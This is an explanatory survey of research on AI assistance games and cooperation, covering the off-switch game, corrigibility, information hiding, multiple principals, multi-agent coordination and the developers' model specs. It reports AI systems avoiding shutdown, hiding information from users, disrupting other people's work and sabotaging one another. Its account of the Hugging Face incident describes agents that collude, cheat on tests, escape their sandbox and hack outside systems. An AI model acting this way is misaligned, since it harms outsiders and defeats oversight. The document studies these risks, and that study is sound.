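An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an AI still has this reason when its goal is the human's own payoff and it is unsure what that payoff is. The AI in their game is considering an action, and it can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

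Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. The AI's options are then worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching off: 0
- Letting the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth more because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If lightning pressed the off-switch half the time instead, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the AI would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the AI gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

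If the AI is certain that the action is worth +10, it expects 10 whether it acts or defers, so it gains nothing by deferring. If it is wrong and the original odds were right, the human gets −2 on average when the AI acts at once, instead of the 6 from deferring. The AI still has the human's payoff as its objective and would pass any test of its intentions.

### Human error and the fully updated AI

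People sometimes press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child a big red off-switch.

How much error the AI should tolerate depends on how sure it is. Suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with some fixed probability, whether that means blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20, the sums come out as follows:

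| AI's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If the human were hopelessly unreliable, the AI would switch itself off in the top row and go ahead without asking in the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a less pessimistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the AI's uncertainty and the human's reliability.

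If designers made the AI less certain than its evidence warrants, it would defer to the human more but do less good. In simulations, this loss grew when the AI had more actions to choose from.

An AI moves down the table as it learns. Once it has studied people long enough, it learns nothing new from the human's decision and has no more reason to defer. Critics call this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a version of it themselves. In their game, the AI can learn about the payoff only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide. Suppose that in the original example the AI could investigate the action's true value, but doing so would reduce its payoff by 1. Disabling the switch and investigating would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, more than the 4.6 it would get by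 deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time.

Two replies are sound within the model. The first is that the human is better off by 0.4 too. An AI that has correctly learned the payoff does what a well-informed human would have chosen, so skipping the question harms nobody. The second is that a human may know things about the world, beyond their own preferences, that the AI doesn't, and then their decision is still informative. But people want an off-switch mainly in case the AI has learned the wrong thing, and an AI that is confidently wrong would make the same calculation.

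### A sign error in the shared goal

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error can make an AI disregard the human's recommendation. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ instead. The result is 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it learns about θ.

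The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. The human loses 50 in each of them, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human can't get a positive average whatever strategy they use. Adding an off-switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects more from carrying on. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. The human then gets 1 in the 90% of cases without the fault and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

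Even this fix is fragile. An AI that foresees the shutdown may act so that the human never gets a chance to press the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes the correct version shut down as well. Carey also tried a reward equal to what the AI would expect from continuing, but then a trivial reward for bypassing the switch brought the problem back.

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover such an AI because it assumes that the AI updates correctly. Carey's AI is uncertain about θ but certain about the formula that contains it. One could extend its uncertainty to the formula, so that an order to stop would count as evidence of a sign error. Carey replies that the designers would then have to include every mistake that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He would rather rely on one small shutdown module that engineers can verify. His example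 proves that such a failure is possible, but it can't show how often it would happen because its probabilities and payoffs are invented.

The mistakes can be much subtler than a wrong sign. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for a class of models of human choice, even a tiny error about how much a person discounts later rewards can lead the learner to infer a goal almost unrelated to the true one. Misjudging how randomly the person chooses doesn't have this effect in the most common model, which suggests that assumptions about discounting need more care than assumptions about randomness.

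### When the human and the AI see different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes a rational human, a perfectly shared payoff and no programming errors.

In their main example, an AI has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

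| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average payoff from agreeing is −1. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because the average is +2. The average payoff over all four combinations is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best plan is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this plan, the AI bypasses the user half the time, and in half of those cases the user ends up worse off than if nothing had happened.

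If the AI could tell the user which kind of code it had, the user could decide every time and expect a payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an AI that can pass on everything it observes can always defer without loss. When the AI can send only a limited set of messages, however, adding one more possible message makes it defer less in some games. Giving the human better information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, showing the user the full version number instead of only the first digit makes a better plan possible. That plan raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3, but under it the AI no longer asks about one of the two kinds of code.

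Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that skips the switch only when this raises the human's payoff can still be a concern, because the payoff in a model may leave out part of what the person cares about (being asked could be one such thing). They use single-round games in which asking does not itself reduce the payoff, and they leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

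### Hiding information from someone whose goal you share

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an AI with exactly the human's payoff may have reason to hide things from the human. They define interfering with the human's observations as taking an action that leaves the human less informed than another action would, when both have the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff.

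A user asks a computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips. An AI knows which versions will work with the user's other software, but the user doesn't. The AI can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whatever the user picks will work.

Each deletion, taken by itself, destroys information. But a user who knows the AI's policy learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which the full list wouldn't have shown. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the AI's policy as a whole does not interfere, even if its single actions do. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world.

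They found two more reasons to interfere, which are harder to justify as ways of sending the user a message. In one example, a user picks a computer for a job from two that both specialise in ordinary processors. The AI makes one look as if it specialises in graphics chips, because the user's choice will then reveal a preference that the AI needs to know for later decisions. Here the AI interferes at the level of the whole policy too. Letting the AI send messages to the user does not remove the incentive, because the information has to come from the user, but letting them communicate in both directions does.

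The other reason is human error. The user chooses between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. In the model of human choice that Emmons and colleagues use, people err more when less is at stake. A reader of the manual often chooses wrongly when the better setting is worth only 1, and averages about 3.86. A reader of the summary treats the better setting as worth 4, the average of 1 and 7, and averages about 3.93. The AI therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual.

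They also simulated a user choosing among five products, with some of each product's value visible only to the user and some only to the AI. When the AI had no private information, every product it hid lowered the payoff. The more the AI knew that the user didn't, the more it gained by hiding products. When the user chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice for the user.

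This objection matters more than the others for telling cooperative systems from competitive ones. In Carey's example the AI has the wrong goal, and the toddler can't judge. In the CUDA example the AI shares the user's payoff exactly, the user is rational, and the user gains. Yet a log of the AI's actions would show it deleting entries from a list that its user had asked to see. A vendor's agent that hid a rival's products might leave a similar log. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to know what the AI knew about the hidden items and whether hiding them left the user better off.

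Knowing whether the AI could have explained itself would also help. An optimal AI in the CUDA example has no need to delete anything if it can message the user without delay or risk of misunderstanding, so hiding entries is harder to excuse when the AI could do that. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant. Their results describe optimal play, which is extremely hard to compute in general, and they did not test human subjects. Real assistants may hide less than the theory allows, or hide things for worse reasons.

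### AssistanceZero

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in small settings, typically a simple grid with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human player sees the blueprint of a house and builds it block by block. The assistant can also place and break blocks but never sees the blueprint. Both players get +1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

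A standard learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The team then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which raised the share of the house it built from 2.2% to 3.5%. They note that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

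AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. Such a search requires knowing what will happen after each move and how good the result is, and here both depend on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero's neural network therefore also learns to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, and the search uses these predictions.

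Training required a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and combined it with planning so that it built about as fast as they did. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in more conventional ways, using this simulated builder and houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
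|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the builder will do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the other misplaced ones itself.

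This is good evidence that the method can produce an assistant that helps real people as well as simulated ones. It is weaker evidence about shared goals in general, because the researchers had a blueprint showing exactly what each player was trying to build, and few tasks outside a game come with one.

### Assistance games for language models

Developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this rewards answers that fool the rater and gives the model little reason to ask what the user meant. They sketch an alternative that treats a chat as an assistance game. One language model plays a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another judges at the end whether the assistant succeeded. For a coding assistant, the hidden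 goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs that the user never noticed.

Most game-theoretic work on training language models uses a different game. According to *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most common formulation has two players. In the standard case, these are two versions of the model competing to produce the answer that people prefer, and one version's gain is the other's loss. This competition between versions doesn't make the resulting model a competitor of its users.

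Several recent projects come closer to the sketch by training assistants to ask good questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game, in which the shared payoff is the value of reaching the user's goal minus a penalty for the conversation. An assistant with that payoff does worse if it drags out the conversation, unlike the time-maximising assistant described earlier. In the experiments, the assistant's model of the user differs from the one that generates the simulated user's replies, so the assistant can't rely on having a perfect model of the user.

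The other papers use a similar method. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) pairs an assistant with a simulated user who knows the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, unchanging model gives to the correct answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards the assistant for the amount of hidden detail it recovers. One version of the assistant trains with patient users. Another trains with users who may end the conversation at any time, which the researchers expected would encourage it to ask the most valuable questions first.

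In all four projects, the simulated user's intention is part of the set-up, so the trainers can score the assistant against it directly. Developers who train on conversations with real customers have no record of what the customer intended, so they have to use a rating or some other proxy. An assistant trained on a proxy shares the customer's goal only to the extent that the proxy is accurate.

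## Which people does a cooperative AI cooperate with?

Suppose Ana and Ben want the same house, and each has an AI agent to bid for it. Ana would pay up to $500,000 and Ben up to $480,000, and the seller would accept $400,000. Each agent raises its bid whenever the other is ahead, until it reaches its owner's limit. Ben's agent drops out at $480,000, and Ana's wins at about that price. Each agent shared its owner's goal exactly, as in the single-human assistance game, and neither made a mistake, but each raised the price for the other's owner. Ana gains $20,000 instead of the $100,000 she would have gained as the only bidder, Ben gains nothing, and the seller gains $80,000.

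The agents could do better for their owners by cooperating with each other. If Ben's agent stays out and Ana pays Ben $30,000 afterwards, Ana gains $70,000, Ben gains $30,000 and the seller gains nothing. Lawyers call this arrangement bid-rigging. The three gains total $100,000 whether or not the agents cooperate, so their cooperation only moves $80,000 from the seller to the buyers. As with the purchasing agent earlier, whether these agents work with people depends on which person we mean.

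### One AI with several principals

A single AI acting for both buyers would have to decide who gets the house. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to cases like this. Each human has a payoff that the AI doesn't know at the start, and the AI tries to maximise some combination of these payoffs, such as their sum or the payoff of whoever is worst off. The designer has to choose the combination, and using a sum again requires measuring the payoffs in common units. Each human tries to maximise only their own payoff, so the AI no longer has quite the same goal as any one human, and people may gain by misleading the AI.

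For example, suppose an AI controls an office thermostat for Ann, who likes 18°C, and Bo, who likes 23°C. It asks both what they want and sets the average, which minimises their total discomfort if discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the ideal. If both are honest, the office gets 20.5°C. But if Bo asks for 28°C, the average is 23°C, which is what he wants. Ann can then ask for 16°C, the lowest setting available, which brings the office to 22°C. If 28°C is the highest setting, neither can gain by changing their request again. Ann ends up worse off than if both had been honest, and the AI can't tell from the requests what went wrong, because two people who liked 21°C and 23°C would have made the same ones.

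In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that this trick works against a widely used family of methods for learning from demonstrations, in which the AI matches the average of what people show it. A strategic person does best by giving the demonstration that moves the average as close as possible to their own ideal. A computer can find that demonstration quickly, so computational difficulty doesn't protect the system.

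A better averaging rule wouldn't solve the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about methods of turning people's choices into a joint outcome. Everyone has a best strategy regardless of what others do only if the method limits the outcome to two possibilities, lets one person choose, or picks at random among methods of these two kinds. An AI that considers three or more outcomes and gives several people a real say will therefore sometimes reward strategic behaviour.

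A person teaching an AI that also serves someone else may do better by misleading it, depending on how far the two people's interests diverge. In a small simulated world with two humans, Fickinger and colleagues found that honest demonstrations served the second human best when the first had partly similar tastes, but a misleading demonstration did better when the two had nothing in common. They also mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its users. In less than a day, pranksters got it to mix racist remarks into its conversation. Tay responded to the people who talked to it most forcefully, to the detriment of Microsoft and everyone else who used it.

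Their remedy is for the AI to learn from behaviour that has direct consequences for the person. If Bo had to spend a trial week at whatever temperature he asked for, asking for 28°C would be unpleasant. Fickinger and colleagues proved that honesty becomes everyone's best strategy once people care enough about the direct results of their demonstrations, relative to what the AI does later. Caring less than that still helps. In a vote among three people over three options, a voter could gain by misreporting in a third of the possible cases when voting had no direct consequences, but in only a ninth when the voter's own choice mattered to them as much as the outcome. However, this method requires people to do much of the work themselves, and the more work an AI takes over, the fewer such demonstrations it can learn from.

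### One agent each, or one agent for everybody

If each person has their own agent, no single AI has to choose between them, but the agents still have to share whatever is scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a shared AI, using five recent models and 77 scenarios, most of them run 20 times in each arrangement. Either a single "coordinator" received everyone's requests, or each person had a separate agent that could message the others. In a third version, the separate agents could not message each other.

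The scenarios came from four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers each want a repair included in a software release, but there isn't enough time to test them all.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. A run scores well if they get an appointment in time and the routine patients they displace get a new one.
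- A group shares a food order or a booking, and one member makes a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that others pay less.

The table below shows the results for the first three settings. Each cell lists the figure for Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everybody | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
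| Software release | Share of the best achievable value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Without messages, the separate agents reached only 7% of the best achievable value in the group orders and 2% with the computing budget.

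Much of this looks like poor coordination rather than a fight between rival representatives. As the research teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the special request nearly always went out to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed the order before the message arrived. Clinic agents often offered urgent patients a later day or a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. In 80% of the harder cases in which an Opus 5 team failed a patient, at least one agent had all the facts showing that the case was urgent.

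Some agents did interfere with other people's work. With the computing budget, agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another AI model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that cancels a colleague's unimportant job may help the group and still be treating the colleague badly.

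Simple changes closed many of the gaps. Adding a team leader told to rank jobs by value made the research teams better than the coordinator when there were four or eight users. Clearer booking instructions raised the clinic teams to 95.3% and 91.8%, also above their coordinators. For the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the check.

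These comparisons require someone to decide what the group should want. The researchers assigned a value to each job and scored the group's total, so a person with a low-value job might well prefer an agent of their own. Colleagues in one laboratory may accept a common ranking of jobs because they share an employer. Ana and Ben have no common employer, and neither would want a team leader who gave the house to the other.

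Separate agents with no common authority may actively work against one another, which is much worse than missing messages. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which several agents shared one codebase, and each had the harmless task of translating it into a different programming language. The agents tried to shut one another down and often escalated to extreme measures, including sabotage.

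### Bystanders

The people in these experiments had an agent. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to someone without one. They measured the effect by "empowerment", which is how much a person's own actions affect what happens next. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose to step left or right, and the two steps lead to different places. Knowing their choice then gives one bit of information about where they end up. If an assistant has blocked both ways, the person stays put whatever they try, so knowing their choice gives no information.

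Yang and colleagues built simulated five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that can block the way. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer where the user wanted to go and help them get there. Neither objective included the bystander. For each row of the table, they tested 100 layouts and counted those in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

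| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant's objective affected the bystander more than its capabilities did, at least once it could do a lot. More capable assistants were not always worse for the bystander. The assistant that served the user's inferred goal learned to freeze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would wander about, so it had less to gain by stopping the bystander from moving.

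In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go there. The study counts this as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. One could object that failing to free somebody is different from locking them in. The percentages therefore include both harm and withheld help, and comparing the assistant with one that did nothing would separate the two better.

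The obvious fix is to give the assistant an objective that includes both people. Yang and colleagues tried one that added the two people's empowerment together, using a further set of layouts. Of the 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, and they point out that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. Their simulated people also never adapted to the assistant, whereas a real bystander might complain or go around it.

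### How developers rank the people involved

A company that sells an AI model has to decide whom the model should obey when its customers disagree. OpenAI gives its decision in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the version of 29 October 2026, which has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

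A faithful model gives some people's instructions priority over others'. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers (the businesses that build products on the model) direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. The model can be faithful without following instructions to the letter. For example, if someone comparing job offers said earlier that they want predictable hours, the model can take this into account as long as it states the assumption and lets the person correct it.

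The public as a whole has no place in this chain of command. In an explanation from March 2026, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that if a model obeyed only the instructions it considered good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions for everybody. That is a serious reason, since the company would be imposing one view on hundreds of millions of users. The disadvantage is that people like the seller of the house have no one in the chain to represent them, though rules about harm and honesty protect them to some extent.

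The October version also changed how the Spec handles side effects, which are changes a model causes beyond its task. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the chain of command essentially unchanged, except that controlling side effects moved from the highest level to the user level, where users can explicitly override principles. This may make little practical difference given what users could already do, but the person affected by a side effect often isn't the user who waived the rule.

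Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly ranks Anthropic, operators (the businesses that deploy Claude) and users, but only as a rough order of trust with exceptions. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Under the constitution, Claude should also be honest and considerate towards the other side when it negotiates for someone, without representing that side's interests. By that standard, Ana's agent could bid against Ben but not lie to him. As thezvi notes, the Spec relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's document emphasises character and virtue.

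Both rankings put businesses above users, which matters when a business earns money from the answer. For example, a travel company's assistant might recommend hotels, some of which pay the company a commission. The company may reasonably limit the assistant to hotels it has contracts with. But if the assistant orders the list by commission and describes the first hotel as the best match for the user, it is working against the user while appearing to help. The Spec lets developers explicitly ask for a particular perspective, so the user's protection depends largely on how the model applies the rule about honesty. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that the Spec describes intended behaviour, which its models don't yet fully match.

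An investigator could test whether commissions influence an assistant's hotel recommendations by keeping the user's request fixed and changing only the commissions. If the recommendation changes with them, the assistant is giving weight to someone else's interests, however friendly it sounds. A single recommendation wouldn't show this, because the hotel with the highest commission may also be the best one.

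### Helping one worker and replacing another

At work, the people who use an AI system may never meet the people who lose by it. A translation agency could give its ten translators an assistant that drafts each text for them to correct. The assistant helps every translator who uses it, but if each can now handle twice as many documents a day, the agency needs only five of them unless more orders come in. The assistant would then have competed with the five who leave, even though it helped them do their work.

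Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, distinguishes automation from augmentation. In automation, the person mostly hands the task over to Claude. In augmentation, they work on it together, for example by taking turns revising a draft or by having Claude check the person's work. Both labels describe conversations rather than effects on jobs, so they don't establish whether Claude is replacing workers or helping them.

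All the translators' conversations in the example would count as augmentation, although half the staff lost their jobs. If a self-employed translator let the model write all her invoices, that would count as automation, even though she only got rid of a chore. Finding out who gained requires knowing who kept the time or money saved, whether demand for the work grew, and what happened to people outside the conversation. Conversation logs don't contain this information, but data on wages, hiring and prices can provide some of it.

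### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, a large group of AI agents harmed outsiders by cooperating closely with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing several models on 898 difficult hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The exercises included 198 that none of the company's models had ever answered correctly, and the agents rarely gave up.

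Some stuck agents left messages in an internal service that other agents could reach, and others began to reply. Agents had done the same during training in May. A repair in early July wiped those earlier messages, but the people in charge of it hadn't realised what the messages were. By 8 July the agents had a message board again, and 93% of the exercises they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

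They found a way onto the internet and looked for the answers. Over the following days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. Greenblatt (2026) summarises an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

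Judged only by how they treated one another, many of these agents were good partners. They divided the work, offered their skills in exchange for help, and waited when one asked the others to. One considered helping another with a problem that had no use for its own task. This behavior is close to the mutual responsiveness and mutual support that Bratman looks for in shared cooperative activity, although the agents also got in one another's way and ignored some requests to pause. OpenAI believes this habit of helping one another grew out of training in which agents were meant to work in teams.

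This cooperation clearly hurt Hugging Face. It also hurt OpenAI, which had wanted to know what each agent could do by itself. The agents' scores didn't improve either. Most of the agents had already got the answers they needed by cheating, but they carried on because they believed the scoring also checked how they had found the answers, which OpenAI's version didn't.

Cooperation also weakened some agents' restraint. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another then posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, although its peer had no authority to give it. Other agents read the board, judged that the activity was wrong and declined to take part. They did not cooperate with the group, but only they still respected the interests of the people outside it.

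Anderson concludes that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. His second example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude to split its work into tasks that looked harmless, and other copies carried them out. A check on one of those copies would have found an assistant doing an ordinary job for its principal. The Hugging Face case supports the conclusion less clearly because, as Anderson notes, the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged misconduct that had started without it. He knew of no agent that had tried to stop the others, but OpenAI reported the same day that a few had taken destructive action to halt the transfer of private data.

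We can't infer from the incident how often deployed assistants would do this, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests and wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning during them. In a later evaluation, running the same exercises with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and controls could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI's response includes training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Anderson points out that an agent trained this way to hold firmly to its assigned goal is harder for a rogue group to recruit, but may also be harder for people to correct and quicker to fight with another person's agent over a shared resource.

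## How are AI systems trained to work well with people?

Agents that practise together can learn to help one another, as OpenAI's agents did. To learn to work with people, they need practice with people, but this is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use simulated partners. Agents trained this way often do well with their simulated partners but worse with humans. People also often cooperate less with machines than with each other.

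### Self-play and private conventions

In self-play, an agent learns a game by repeatedly playing it with copies of itself. This method produced champion programs for Go and StarCraft. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that self-play suits those games because they are competitive. A program that plans for the strongest possible opponent can only gain when a human plays worse than that. But in a common-interest game, an unexpected move by the human hurts both players. In one example, a program goes left because it expects its partner to help it get a payoff of 8, but it gets 1 when the partner does something else.

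This can happen even when the human makes no mistake. Two people who meet in a corridor can both step to their left or both step to their right, and either works. Copies of one agent settle on one of these and never need to learn the other. Some conventions are much stranger. In Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other limited hints, agents that trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

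Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks make soup from three onions, put it in a dish and serve it, and both get the same reward. Neither cook has a hidden goal, unlike in AssistanceZero's building game, so the challenge is coordination. The team trained self-play agents for each of five kitchens. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a model to imitate the players, and trained another agent with that model as its partner.

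In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if all traffic would go clockwise, or all of it anticlockwise, during a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the two cooks kept colliding until the human gave way. The agent trained with imitated humans tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions. In another kitchen, a self-play agent waited at its usual pot while the human filled the other one.

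Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with imitations of human players scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. A team can therefore score fairly well even when the person does all the adapting.

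### A population of partners

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that a varied set of artificial partners could replace the recordings of people. Their procedure works like this:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start, so that they settle on different conventions.
2. Save three versions of each: untrained, half as good as it will become, and fully trained. This gives 96 partners with different levels of skill.
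3. Stop these partners from learning any further, and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with all of them. Since the partners can't adjust to the new agent, it has to adjust to them.

In the test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds with various agents. On average, they served more soup with the new agent than with agents trained by self-play or alongside an imitation of a human, and they also preferred it as a partner. One participant said that some of the partners seemed to get stuck until the human moved out of their way.

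The unskilled partners were essential. When Strouse and colleagues left out the untrained and half-trained versions, the number of dishes delivered fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model of a human player, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. A person who has just learned the rules presumably plays more like a half-trained agent than like an expert.

These partners differed in skill and habits, but they had all trained for the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of a human preference that this training leaves out. In a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every partner in the population makes onion soup. If a human who dislikes onions starts on tomato soup, the agent trained with them spoils the plan. Both players get the same points, but the person also cares about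 avoiding onions, which the points don't measure.

Researchers still use the basic design of the 2019 and 2021 experiments. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that have used Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Nearly all of them vary the partner but keep the kitchen fixed, and the resulting agents fail in kitchens they haven't seen. Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019 that self-play across many kitchens might force agents to learn more general conventions. Later work found that this helps with human partners, but Zhang and colleagues show that it isn't enough. In a simple game where two agents must meet at the same goal, an agent trained by self-play in many layouts did only about half as well as Zhang and colleagues' agent when both the partner and the layout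 were new.

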